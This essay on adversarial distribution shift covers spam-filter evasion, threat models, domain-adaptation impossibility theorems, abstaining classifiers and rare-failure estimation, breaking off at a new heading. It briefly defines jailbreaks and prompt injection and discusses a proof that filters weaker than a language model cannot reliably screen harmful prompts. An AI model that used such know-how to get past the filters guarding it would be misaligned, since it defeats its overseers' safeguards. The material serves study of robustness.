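# Adversarial distribution shift: why the ways real inputs break training assumptions cannot all be listed in advance

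## What a model assumes about its inputs and how the assumption fails

Adversarial distribution shift is a change in the inputs to a machine learning model that someone makes in order to cause the model to fail. The concept of a distribution comes from statistics and describes how likely different inputs and their correct answers are. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Most shifts are unintended and happen because seasons change, fashions pass or people buy new phones. The idea of an adversary comes from computer security and refers to a person who studies the model and picks inputs that it will get wrong. Spammers have done this to email filters for more than twenty years, and people who try to talk a chatbot out of its rules do it now.

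Developers usually prepare by listing the shifts they expect and training or testing against each one. These lists keep turning out to be incomplete. The reason shifts are missing determines whether a longer list would solve the problem or no list could.

### What a test score promises

To build an email spam filter, for example, developers start with a training set of a few thousand past messages, each correctly labeled "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. A filter that only stored those messages would match every label and still be useless on new mail, so the developers measure accuracy on a second batch, the test set, which they keep out of training.

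Suppose the filter errs on 200 of 10,000 held-out messages, an error rate of 2 percent. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or about 0.14 of a percentage point, so the true rate very probably lies between 1.7 and 2.3 percent. This estimate applies to future mail only if that mail comes from the same distribution as the held-out messages. The standard-error formula also requires the messages to be independent of one another, because errors on dependent messages can cluster. Together, these two conditions make up the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". In *A Research Agenda*, a short position paper from Google Brain, Goodfellow (2019) states it as the assumption that every training and test example is drawn independently from a single, unchanging distribution, written p_data.

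Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average. It doesn't identify which messages make up the 2 percent, and it gives almost no information about rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. Nobody would mind that failure rate in ordinary mail, but an attacker looking for a failure does not sample at random.

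### Three ways the mail can change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as a difference between training and use in the joint probability P(x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct answer. This probability can be written as either P(x) times P(y given x) or P(y) times P(x given y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

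In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. In April 2003, a wave of spam advertised decks of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how the campaign grew and then abated quickly. These advertisements would have counted as spam a year earlier too, but their frequency changed, and a filter trained without similar examples had little evidence for classifying them.

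A second kind of shift, called prior probability shift or label shift, changes how common spam is but not what spam or legitimate mail looks like. Fawcett compared one person's archive of spam from 2002 with a count of legitimate mail from Fawcett's own inbox, and the weekly share of spam ranged from 67 to 99 percent. That estimate is rough because it combines two people's mail, but in a second data set, a single user's email over one month, the daily share ranged from 32 to 90 percent. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives a simpler example, in which half the training messages are spam but only a tenth of the real ones are. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter catches 95 percent of spam and wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate mail. Its overall accuracy is then 95 percent on both a balanced test set and the real mailbox. On the test set, 5 percent of the flagged messages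 are legitimate. In the real mailbox, the filter flags 9.5 spam messages and 4.5 legitimate ones out of every hundred received, so about a third of the messages in the spam folder are legitimate.

Concept drift is a change over time in P(y given x), the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a shop's legitimate newsletter becomes spam once the user unsubscribes, even if its content is identical. Training on the old examples then makes the model less accurate, because their answers are now wrong.

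Which of these kinds a change belongs to depends on what one counts as the input. Fawcett notes that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam before the "Nigerian money" fraud became popular. For a person reading whole letters, this is covariate shift, since such letters were always fraudulent and only became more common. For a filter whose only input is a list of words, it is concept drift, because the word "nigeria" became a stronger sign of spam, and Fawcett classifies it this way. Researchers also define the terms differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one by a member of their own team under which P(y given x) does change. Malware researchers often use "concept drift" for any change over time, while *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android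 malware detectors, uses "temporal drift" for all three kinds.

An attacker may change both factors at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mostly set this case aside because they thought it was rarer than the others and, for the time being, impossible to solve.

### When the change depends on the model

Spammers would have sent the playing-card advertisements whatever filter people were using. They also change their messages to get past the filter, and in 2004 researchers began to treat those changes as a separate problem. At the MIT Spam Conference that year, John Graham-Cumming, who catalogued spammers' tricks, showed how a second statistical filter could learn, from the target filter's responses, which innocent words to add to a message to get it through. Some months later, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest as a formal game in *Adversarial Classification*. They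 argued that methods for coping with concept drift were inadequate because those methods let the source of the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier.

Their experiment shows the difference using a naive Bayes spam filter, the standard kind at the time. For each word, the filter computes the logarithm of P(word given spam) divided by P(word given legitimate), which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in ordinary mail. It adds up these scores and classifies the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. An attacker who knows the scores adds the words with the most negative scores first and stops when the total drops below the threshold, leaving the advertisement intact. The test collection had 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94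 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested a shift that no attacker had designed. They took classifiers trained on the linguists' mail and ran them on a different collection, whose legitimate messages dealt with conferences and jobs. The classifiers did only marginally worse than ones trained on that second collection. The test covered one pair of data sets and left out differences in how common spam was, so it does not show that natural shift is harmless. An attack using twenty well-chosen words did far more damage than the change of collection, but the attacker had complete knowledge of the filter.

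An input is adversarial because of how it was chosen, not because of what it contains. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes using a phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model returned only the tag "material", whereas members of Goodfellow's family could at least tell that it was fruit. A shopper might have taken the same picture by accident, but Goodfellow counts it as an adversarial example because it came from a deliberate search for a setting that would fool the model.

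The i.i.d. assumption has two halves, and Goodfellow's 2019 paper sorts attacks by which half they break. An attacker breaks "identical" by drawing inputs from a new distribution, p_adv. In most research this means taking an ordinary input x with its correct answer y and searching a set S of permitted changes for the change η that makes

L(f(x, η), y)

as large as possible, where f(x, η) is the altered input and L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's answer is. Inputs made like this are strange, but each is still independent of the last. An attacker breaks "independent" by choosing inputs in the light of what happened to earlier ones. A spammer can open an account with the target's email provider, send it fifty versions of an advertisement, see which arrive, and mail the best one to everybody; in its crudest form the attack finds one mistake and repeats it. Goodfellow complained that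 nearly all defenses dealt with the first sort and ignored the second, and reserved the phrase "adversarial distribution shift" for the first. But a spammer who floods a filter with one successful message has also changed the mix of inputs, so it makes sense to use the phrase for both.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues had already observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that the i.i.d. assumption fails if an adversary can create correlations between data points, or if the adversary's data come from another distribution. They regarded the assumption that training data and later data share a distribution as the fundamental weak point of learning algorithms. Goodfellow added that fixing one of these failures may not fix the other.

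How much the second half matters depends on what an attacker risks by failing. Goodfellow compares an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded door with a propagandist who wants a faked picture to pass a detector of fakes. The intruder risks arrest with each attempt, unless the same system is for sale and the intruder can practice at home. The propagandist can upload candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones pass, at no risk.

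### Threat models and capability sets

Security researchers write such circumstances down in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the spam filter, the attacker wants to get advertisements into the inbox and has no interest in getting legitimate mail blocked. The attacker's knowledge can range from "white-box" access, which includes every internal number in the filter, to "black-box" access, which at most allows sending messages and seeing the verdicts. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following an old principle from cryptography that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret.

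The assumption about what an attacker can do needs a limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limits could alter the model's own internal numbers, and no defense against bad inputs would help. A claim of safety also needs a limit to be testable, because without one it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Some limits exist in practice. Huang and colleagues note that the sender of an email controls every word of it but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time.

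A capability set is the list of changes that a threat model allows an attacker to make. In Dalvi's experiment, the attacker could only add words, up to 20 of them, and a naive Bayes filter missed all 481 spam messages. When the attacker could instead only swap up to 20 words for synonyms, the filter missed 408. In McFadden and colleagues' work, the capability set consists of inserting code fragments from harmless apps into a malicious app without changing what the malicious app does. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, therefore means little without the threat model, and *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of robots and similar systems, warns against comparing such rates across threat models.

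The defender chooses the capability set, and defenders have tended to choose a small one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) rank attackers by how freely they can choose an input. The most constrained attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that no person could notice. The second may change it visibly as long as the content survives, the third may submit anything that does not look suspicious, the fourth may submit anything that carries a certain payload, and the fifth may submit anything. Much research on image classifiers had assumed an attacker near the constrained end, but real attackers often have more freedom. For example, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright detection, and their viewers tolerate the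 visible changes because they want to see the fight.

### From spam filters to language models

The preference for tiny changes goes back to 2013, when Battista Biggio's group and then Christian Szegedy's showed that an attacker could work out an effective attack from a model's gradients, which indicate how each small change to an input alters the output. Szegedy's group found that changes too slight for a person to see could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Goodfellow, who helped write the group's paper, coined the term "adversarial examples" for such pictures. Small changes were also convenient because an image that has barely changed keeps its correct answer, so nobody has to label it again.

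Language models have brought the subject back to something more like spam, where the attacker writes freely. A user may try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its makers meant it to refuse. An outsider may try prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI system that reads it acts for the outsider instead of its user. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives (2025)* applies the older vocabulary to these attacks, describing them by the knowledge of the model they require, the constraints on them and the computing effort they take. A constraint that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount is easy to state and check, but it is hard to think of a similar rule for what a person may type to a chatbot.

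### Why a failure may be missing from the list

A developer's list of expected failures can lack an entry for three quite different reasons.

A failure may go unlisted because nobody looked for it, even though someone could have foreseen it. One example is the vulnerability of naive Bayes spam filters to added words. It follows from the way the filter adds up its scores, so a developer could have found it in an afternoon, before any spammer did.

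A failure is unforeseeable if nobody could have listed it in advance with what was known at the time. Whether a failure meets that definition depends on how specific the list has to be, and people who call a failure unforeseeable often don't specify this. In 2001, no developer of a spam filter could have predicted emails selling playing cards of wanted Iraqi officials, but anyone could have correctly predicted that "some new product will suddenly fill the mailbox". The general prediction is a reason to retrain often, but it does not supply the examples that the filter would have needed.

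Sometimes an attacker invents the failure in response to the defense. Fawcett describes an example from spam filtering. Filters first checked subject lines for phrases like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", then scanned the body for words like "viagra". Spammers responded by putting invisible HTML comments in the middle of words, so that readers saw the whole word but the filter found only fragments. They would have had no reason to do this if filters weren't scanning for those words. Filters then learned to strip out the comments and treat them as evidence of spam, and spammers began padding their messages with common English words.

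Whether the defender can sample the attacks in advance depends on who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if the attacker has to commit first, the attacks form a distribution like any other, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. There is no fixed distribution to sample if the defender commits first and the attacker works from the finished model. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides of their spam game keep moving, the filter's performance swung between two levels without reaching an equilibrium. The innocent words that the attacker added came to look like signs of spam, so the attacker dropped them, and they began to look innocent again.

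A defender can calculate some of these replies in advance. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that calculated how the spammer would alter each message and adjusted for it. When the spammer added words, this filter missed 93 of the 481, about as many as the original filter had missed with no attacker. But they had built the filter around a specified set of changes the spammer could make and a penalty for each, and that set did not include splitting words with HTML comments.

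The three reasons call for different remedies. If a failure was missed because nobody looked, developers should test more. If nobody could have known about it in advance, a longer list helps little, and monitoring the system in use helps more. If attackers respond to each defense, every new entry on the list may prompt an attack that isn't on it. Proofs, statistical estimates, controlled experiments, long-run records, incident reports and surveys can all reveal failures missing from somebody's list, so readers need to check which of the three reasons each kind of evidence supports. For example, a survey in which engineers admitted to skipping tests would be good evidence that nobody looked, but not that nobody could have known.

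## What can be proved about inputs unlike the training data

A proof can come closer than a survey of engineers to showing that a failure was unforeseeable, because it can cover every learning algorithm, including those that nobody has written yet. If the training data and the new inputs together do not determine the correct answers, no algorithm that uses only them can reliably get those answers right. How far a proof applies to a real spam filter or chatbot depends on how closely the system meets the proof's conditions.

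### Twelve points on a line

Developers often have plenty of new inputs but no correct answers for them. An email company, for example, may have labels for its old customers' mail but none for a new customer's. Theorists call learning in this situation domain adaptation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked what must be true of the old and new data for it to work.

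One of their examples needs only twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11 from left to right. The six odd-numbered points are the training examples, and their correct answer is 0. The six even-numbered points are the inputs the model will receive in use, and their correct answer is 1. The learner must pick a threshold rule, which outputs 1 for points to the left of some cut and 0 for points at the cut or to its right.

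To be right about every training point, the rule must answer 0 at point 1, so the cut must be at point 1 or further left. The rule then also answers 0 at points 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and is wrong about all five. It is right about point 0 only if the cut is to the right of that point. So a rule that is right about every training point is wrong about at least five of the six test points. (The paper states a minimum error of 1 − ξ, where ξ is the gap between neighboring points. For the twelve points in its figure, that would be 21/23, a little more than the 5/6 found by counting.) With k points of each kind, the rule is wrong about at least k − 1 of the k test points, so the error rate approaches 100 percent as k grows.

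Two reasonable checks would not reveal the problem in this example. Each point's correct answer stays the same between training and use, so this is covariate shift, which sounds like the mildest kind. The training and test points are also spread out almost identically, since the numbers of odd and even points on any stretch of the line differ by at most one. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the result would still hold if each test point had a tiny probability of appearing in training, so the problem doesn't come from the two sets having no point in common.

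### Which assumptions are enough

What the example lacks is a single rule that does well on both sets of points. Wherever the cut goes, it produces at least five mistakes among the twelve. An earlier theorem, from 2006, shows why this matters. For any rule h in the class that the learner is choosing from,

error of h in use ≤ error of h in training + D + λ

D measures how different the old and new inputs look. Any two rules in the class disagree on some region of inputs (for thresholds, an interval), and the share of old inputs in that region may differ from the share of new inputs. D is twice the largest such difference. λ is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class can achieve. In the example, D is 1/3 and λ is 5/6. They add up to more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. When both are small, a learner that fits only the training data can still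 do well on the new inputs.

Covariate shift does not appear in that bound, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that it cannot replace either term. If the learner has no labeled examples from the new distribution, covariate shift is not enough to guarantee low error when combined with only similar-looking inputs (a small D) or only the existence of a rule that works on both distributions (a small λ). In either case, for any learning algorithm and any amount of labeled old data and unlabeled new data, some assignment of correct answers gives the algorithm at least an even chance of getting half or more of the new inputs wrong.

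The proof compares two worlds that differ only in the correct answers for the even points, which are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. In both worlds, the learner trains on the odd points and receives any number of even points without their answers. Because these data are the same in both worlds, the learner behaves the same way in both, and each answer it gives for an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on the even points in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. More data of the same kind would not help, because they would also be identical in both worlds.

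A correct answer for one even point would tell the two worlds apart. The failure is therefore unforeseeable only to someone who has no other data, and a developer who can pay a person to label some of the new mail can get more. Later work shows the same pattern. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates seven papers with hardness results. Five prove something impossible, all for learners that have no labeled examples from the new distribution. The other two allow such examples and deal with how many a learner needs.

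A developer also needs labels to know whether the 2006 guarantee applies. Unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate D, but working out λ requires correct answers from the new distribution. Most of the guarantees in Redko and colleagues' survey contain a term that the learner cannot estimate. Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that an expert in the field, such as a doctor or a mail administrator, could judge from experience. They thought very few of the assumptions in use were intuitive, precise and strong enough to support a guarantee.

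Using the unlabeled inputs to adjust training can increase errors. One proposed method gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else, and all the new inputs fall between 0.9 and 1. A threshold learner, which answers 1 below some cut and 0 above it, puts its cut at 0.7 if it weights all training examples equally, because it then errs only on the last tenth of the data. It therefore answers 0 to every new input. A learner that re-weights the examples concentrates on those above 0.9, moves its cut to 1 and answers 1 to every new input. The learner has the same data whether the correct answers above 0.9 are still 1 or have switched to 0, which would be concept drift. Re-weighting lowers the error rate on the new inputs from 100 percent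 to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100 percent in the second.

### Letting the classifier decline to answer

All these theorems assume that the model has to answer every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement and proves a guarantee for test inputs chosen by an attacker who may submit anything, in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues' ranking, however different it is from the training data. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training examples, their correct answers and the learning algorithm.

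The guarantee requires that the model be able to abstain and that it receive a batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. Abstention is necessary because the training data may give no basis for classifying other inputs. If every training example were the same message, for example, the model could guarantee few errors only by abstaining on all other messages.

A simple example shows why the learner needs a batch of test inputs. Suppose that the correct answer is 1 inside some unknown interval on a line and 0 outside it, and that every training example has the answer 0. The interval must then lie in one of the gaps between training examples, but the learner cannot tell which. If it had to decide what to reject before seeing any test inputs, it could guarantee no errors only by rejecting all the gaps, and so nearly every new input, including harmless ones. With the batch,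 it can reject only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs and answer 0 in the others. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. An attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it crowds a gap in this way, and a model that judges each input separately cannot detect this.

The order of moves also differs from the spam contest that Dalvi and colleagues studied, where the attacker worked from a finished filter. Here the learner trains a classifier h, the attacker studies it and picks the test batch, and the learner makes the last move by deciding which inputs to reject.

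The learner makes that decision with an algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues call Rejectron. It searches the class of rules for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. If the two rules disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, the algorithm rejects every input on which they disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no rule that agrees with h on every training example disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch. Each round of rejections removes more than ε of the batch, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds.

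This works because the true rule is a possible rival: by assumption it belongs to the class, and it agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs and the search would have continued. The algorithm does not need to identify the true rule, and never does. It accepts most ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

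### What the guarantee costs

Two numbers determine how strong the guarantee is. One is n, the number of labeled training examples, which Goldwasser and colleagues set equal to the number of test inputs. The other is d, the VC dimension of the class of rules, a standard measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals.

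Ignoring logarithmic factors, both the error rate in use and the rate at which the model rejects ordinary inputs are of order √(d/n). Without any shift, the usual error bound is of order d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000 training examples, √(d/n) is 1 percent and d/n is 0.01 percent. Including constants and logarithms raises the 1 percent figure to about 6 percent for attacker-chosen batches, and halving that takes roughly four times as many examples. A better algorithm would not remove the gap between the two orders, because Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed classes of rules for which no learner can beat order √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabeled test inputs. For large neural networks, whose VC dimension is typically at least their number of adjustable weights, the bound usually exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing.

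Noise makes the bound worse. If even the best rule in the class gets a fraction η of inputs wrong, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is 1 percent, that is around 10 percent.

There can be no fixed ceiling on how many test inputs the model rejects, because if all of them are strange it ought to reject them all. The available bound is relative:

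rejections in use ≤ rejections of ordinary inputs + distance between the distributions

The distance is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. Suppose a filter rejects 1 percent of ordinary mail and an attacker replaces 30 percent of the messages in a batch. The filter then rejects at most 31 percent of the batch, and the untouched messages it rejects make up at most 1 percent of the batch. The attacker can fill the review queue with attack messages but cannot get much of other people's mail rejected. If the old and new inputs do not overlap at all, the distance is 1 and the model may reject everything, which makes its error rate zero but leaves it useless on the new inputs.

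A second bound covers inputs that have become more common. Rejected messages that are at most five times as frequent as they were in training make up at most 5 percent of all the new mail in this example, which is five times the filter's rejection rate on ordinary mail. A sudden increase in advertisements that were already present in small numbers would therefore not force the filter to reject them.

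The guarantee depends on correct answers staying the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images. Under United States law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so the answer is stable until the law changes. The guarantee doesn't cover a newsletter that becomes spam when its reader unsubscribes, because the new correct rule contradicts the training data and Rejectron considers only alternative rules that agree with those data. Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against using the method when the training data leave out a group of people, as can happen in guessing gender from photographs of faces, because rejections may fall mostly on that group. In such cases they prefer collecting better data or not using machine learning.

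The check needs a batch of inputs, but a website can still classify each image as it arrives. It can then run the check once a day and take down any rejected images its staff find objectionable.

### Rejecting a batch and rejecting a message

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a set of examples, and for many simple classes of rules nobody knows a fast way to do this. In 2024, researchers looking for faster methods began to study a coarser alarm, which either accepts a whole batch of new inputs, with a guarantee of few errors, or rejects the whole batch. It must accept when the distribution of inputs has not changed. This seems easier than picking out suspicious inputs one by one, and the researchers found fast algorithms for training data that follow certain simple distributions.

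Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in May 2026, in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, that rejecting whole batches of inputs is in general no easier than rejecting single inputs. If the training data may follow any distribution, one can convert any polynomial-time algorithm for rejecting batches into a polynomial-time algorithm for rejecting single inputs. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) Researchers already knew how to convert in the other direction, so the two tasks are equivalent.

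The conversion starts from the fact that an algorithm that rejects a batch has detected some difference between it and ordinary data. Take a batch of m ordinary inputs, which the algorithm would accept, and replace them one at a time with new inputs until the whole batch is new. The chance of acceptance falls over the m swaps, so at least one swap causes at least 1/m of the fall. Fixing the rest of the batch at that step gives a very weak test of whether a single input is ordinary or new. Klivans and colleagues chain many such tests to sort inputs into regions. Where a region contains almost only new inputs, the model abstains. Where the batch algorithm accepts a region's inputs, the model uses that algorithm's classifier. In regions that new inputs hardly ever reach, the model can give any answer, because mistakes there add little to its error on new inputs.

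A halfspace is a very common kind of rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as the naive Bayes spam filter does. Earlier work had shown that rejecting single inputs is hard for halfspaces, so the equivalence implies that rejecting whole batches is hard too. A fast method with error rate ε would also give a fast way to learn, from ordinary data with no shift, a rule that answers "yes" only where about 1/ε different halfspaces all do. As of May 2026, nobody knew a fast algorithm for learning such a combination of even two halfspaces. Even simpler rules flag a message if it contains every word on some list. A fast coarse alarm for those would give a fast way to learn rules of the form "all of these words, or all of those", which theorists call DNFs. Learning DNFs quickly was another long-standing open problem.

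So a developer might have enough data for the abstention guarantee and still be unable to compute which inputs to reject. Klivans and colleagues solved this problem for halfspaces by letting the learner request the correct answer for any input before it sees new ones. The learner requests answers for random points, uses them to estimate the boundary, and classifies only inputs far enough from it. It then rescales the remaining training inputs and repeats the process until it can classify nearly all of them. This runs in polynomial time for any distributions. However, the learner can request an answer for any point in the mathematical space, and many of those points would not correspond to a message that a person could read and judge.

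### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Chatbot makers often screen requests with a smaller model before passing them to the main model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses a computation that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

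The result assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computing to solve. If the model cooperates with the attacker, Ball and colleagues can extend the result to every filter that runs in polynomial time, using only standard cryptographic assumptions. When the model and attacker share a secret, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. When they do not, it assumes that public-key encryption is possible. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem for filters that check the model's output, which applies when it is computationally hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

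This result is compatible with the one in the paper on abstention, because Rejectron works only if the true rule belongs to the class that the learner searches. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the true rule is whether a prompt will lead the model to produce something harmful, and determining that takes more computation than the filter can do.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses that seemed artificial have become real before. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which someone stole more than 60 million dollars through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. That is a good reason not to ignore the theorem, but it is not evidence about any chatbot now in use. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a filter that takes little computation will protect every possible model. It does not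 estimate how often such a filter fails on an actual model, and its main version does not cover filters that are as powerful as the model or can inspect the model's internal workings.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

Ben-David's impossibility theorems and Goldwasser's abstention guarantee do not depend on any problem being slow to solve. In Ben-David's theorems, the learner fails because it lacks information that unlimited computing would not supply. The hardness results of Klivans and colleagues and the filter theorems do assume that certain problems cannot be solved quickly. A famous assumption of that kind turned out to be false in October 2026.

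In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables in each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that runs in time roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)), as described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation within days. Many earlier proofs that some problem is hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that the problem is hard.

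The results in this section rest on other assumptions, which the new algorithm does not contradict. It is still very far from polynomial time, which it would have to reach to give a fast way of learning DNFs or reversing a one-way function. Its exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows extremely slowly, so for large n the algorithm is slower than one that takes time 2^(n^0.99). It also does not contradict the cryptographic assumptions cited by Klivans and colleagues, under which learning combinations of many halfspaces takes more than polynomial time. The best-known time-lock puzzle requires someone to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Anyone who found the primes could take a shortcut, but known factoring methods are already much faster than translating factoring into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm.

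The algorithm makes even less difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The assumptions have survived so far, but they are not certain. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), one reason to believe a problem is hard is that many people have tried and failed to solve it quickly. The post calls this "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had this kind of support for 27 years. If someone finds a fast way to learn DNFs, the argument that coarse alarms are hard for simple word-list rules will fail, but the equivalence between rejecting batches and rejecting single inputs will still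 hold.

### Whether a system needs to survive the worst case

One could accept all these theorems and still think the standard they set is too strict, because a theorem about the worst possible shift doesn't show how likely that shift is. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model has to be robust only to the shifts expected in use.

Vandenburgh's argument starts from a widely held view in philosophy that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been wrong. Suppose that a Covid detector works well but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, a doctor can rely on the detector. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the doctor cannot rely on it even when it happens to be right, because the patient could easily have had SARS. Whether the doctor can rely on the detector depends on the mix of patients in that hospital, so it does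 not matter if the detector would misidentify a disease that nobody there has. Similarly, visitors to an ordinary zoo know that they are looking at zebras, even though someone could paint mules to look like zebras.

This is a fair reply to Ben-David's theorems when the shift is a natural one. In their proof, the correct answers for the new inputs are chosen after the learning algorithm is fixed, so as to make that algorithm fail, and no hospital expects its patients' diagnoses to be chosen that way. For shifts that a developer does expect and can sample, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to train one classifier with a guarantee for k listed distributions at once, given unlabeled inputs from each. To keep the same guaranteed error on every distribution as the list grows, the labeled data must grow roughly as (k + 1)², so nine expected shifts require about 25 times as much as one.

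The reply is much weaker when someone chooses the shift. A spammer cannot decide whether a message is spam, but can decide which messages to send, and the effect is the same. In the example of the twelve points, somebody who profits from wrong answers and knows that the model answers 0 at the even points will send only even points. How likely a shift is then depends on which model the developer releases. The padded advertisements in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment would have been extremely rare before the filter existed, but they are what to expect once a spammer knows the filter's scores. Vandenburgh recognizes that people change their behavior when they learn how an algorithm works, and counts a likely attack among the shifts that a model must withstand. But if "expected" includes whatever a well-informed attacker would try, the developer must again prepare for the worst case, limited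 only by what the attacker is able to do.

Vandenburgh also suggests keeping attackers away from the inputs. A hospital can do this fairly well if its scans come straight from its own machines, but email providers and companies that offer public chatbots cannot, because their systems have to read messages from strangers. Vandenburgh concedes in a footnote that full robustness to attack may be necessary where developers cannot secure the inputs and the adversaries are likely to be sophisticated, such as in detecting fake accounts on social media.

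## Estimating failures that have not yet been seen

A developer who follows Vandenburgh's advice and prepares only for the shifts expected in use needs to know how much those expectations leave out. The developer can estimate this statistically without naming the missing failures. The estimates depend on the i.i.d. assumption, so they hold only while new inputs come from the same source as those already counted.

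### When no failure has turned up

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 ordinary messages through a filter and finds no failures. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.03 percent for 10,000 messages. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

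Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. Researchers can count zero cases of a harm because they missed it, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using the rule only after asking how thoroughly they looked. Similarly, if a filter lets a fraudulent message through and nobody notices, the developer will count that message as a trial without a failure.

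The rule covers every kind of failure, whether or not anyone has listed it, provided that the people checking the trials would recognize any failure they saw. But the upper limit it gives can be too high to be reassuring when a system is heavily used. A million clean tests put the failure rate below 3 in a million, and a chatbot with that rate would fail 3,000 times a day if it answered a billion questions daily. For this reason, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that developers never observed to become prominent in use.

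Self-driving cars have the same problem. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. In an abstract quoted in the blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimate that the distance needed is hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

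### Counting the types seen once

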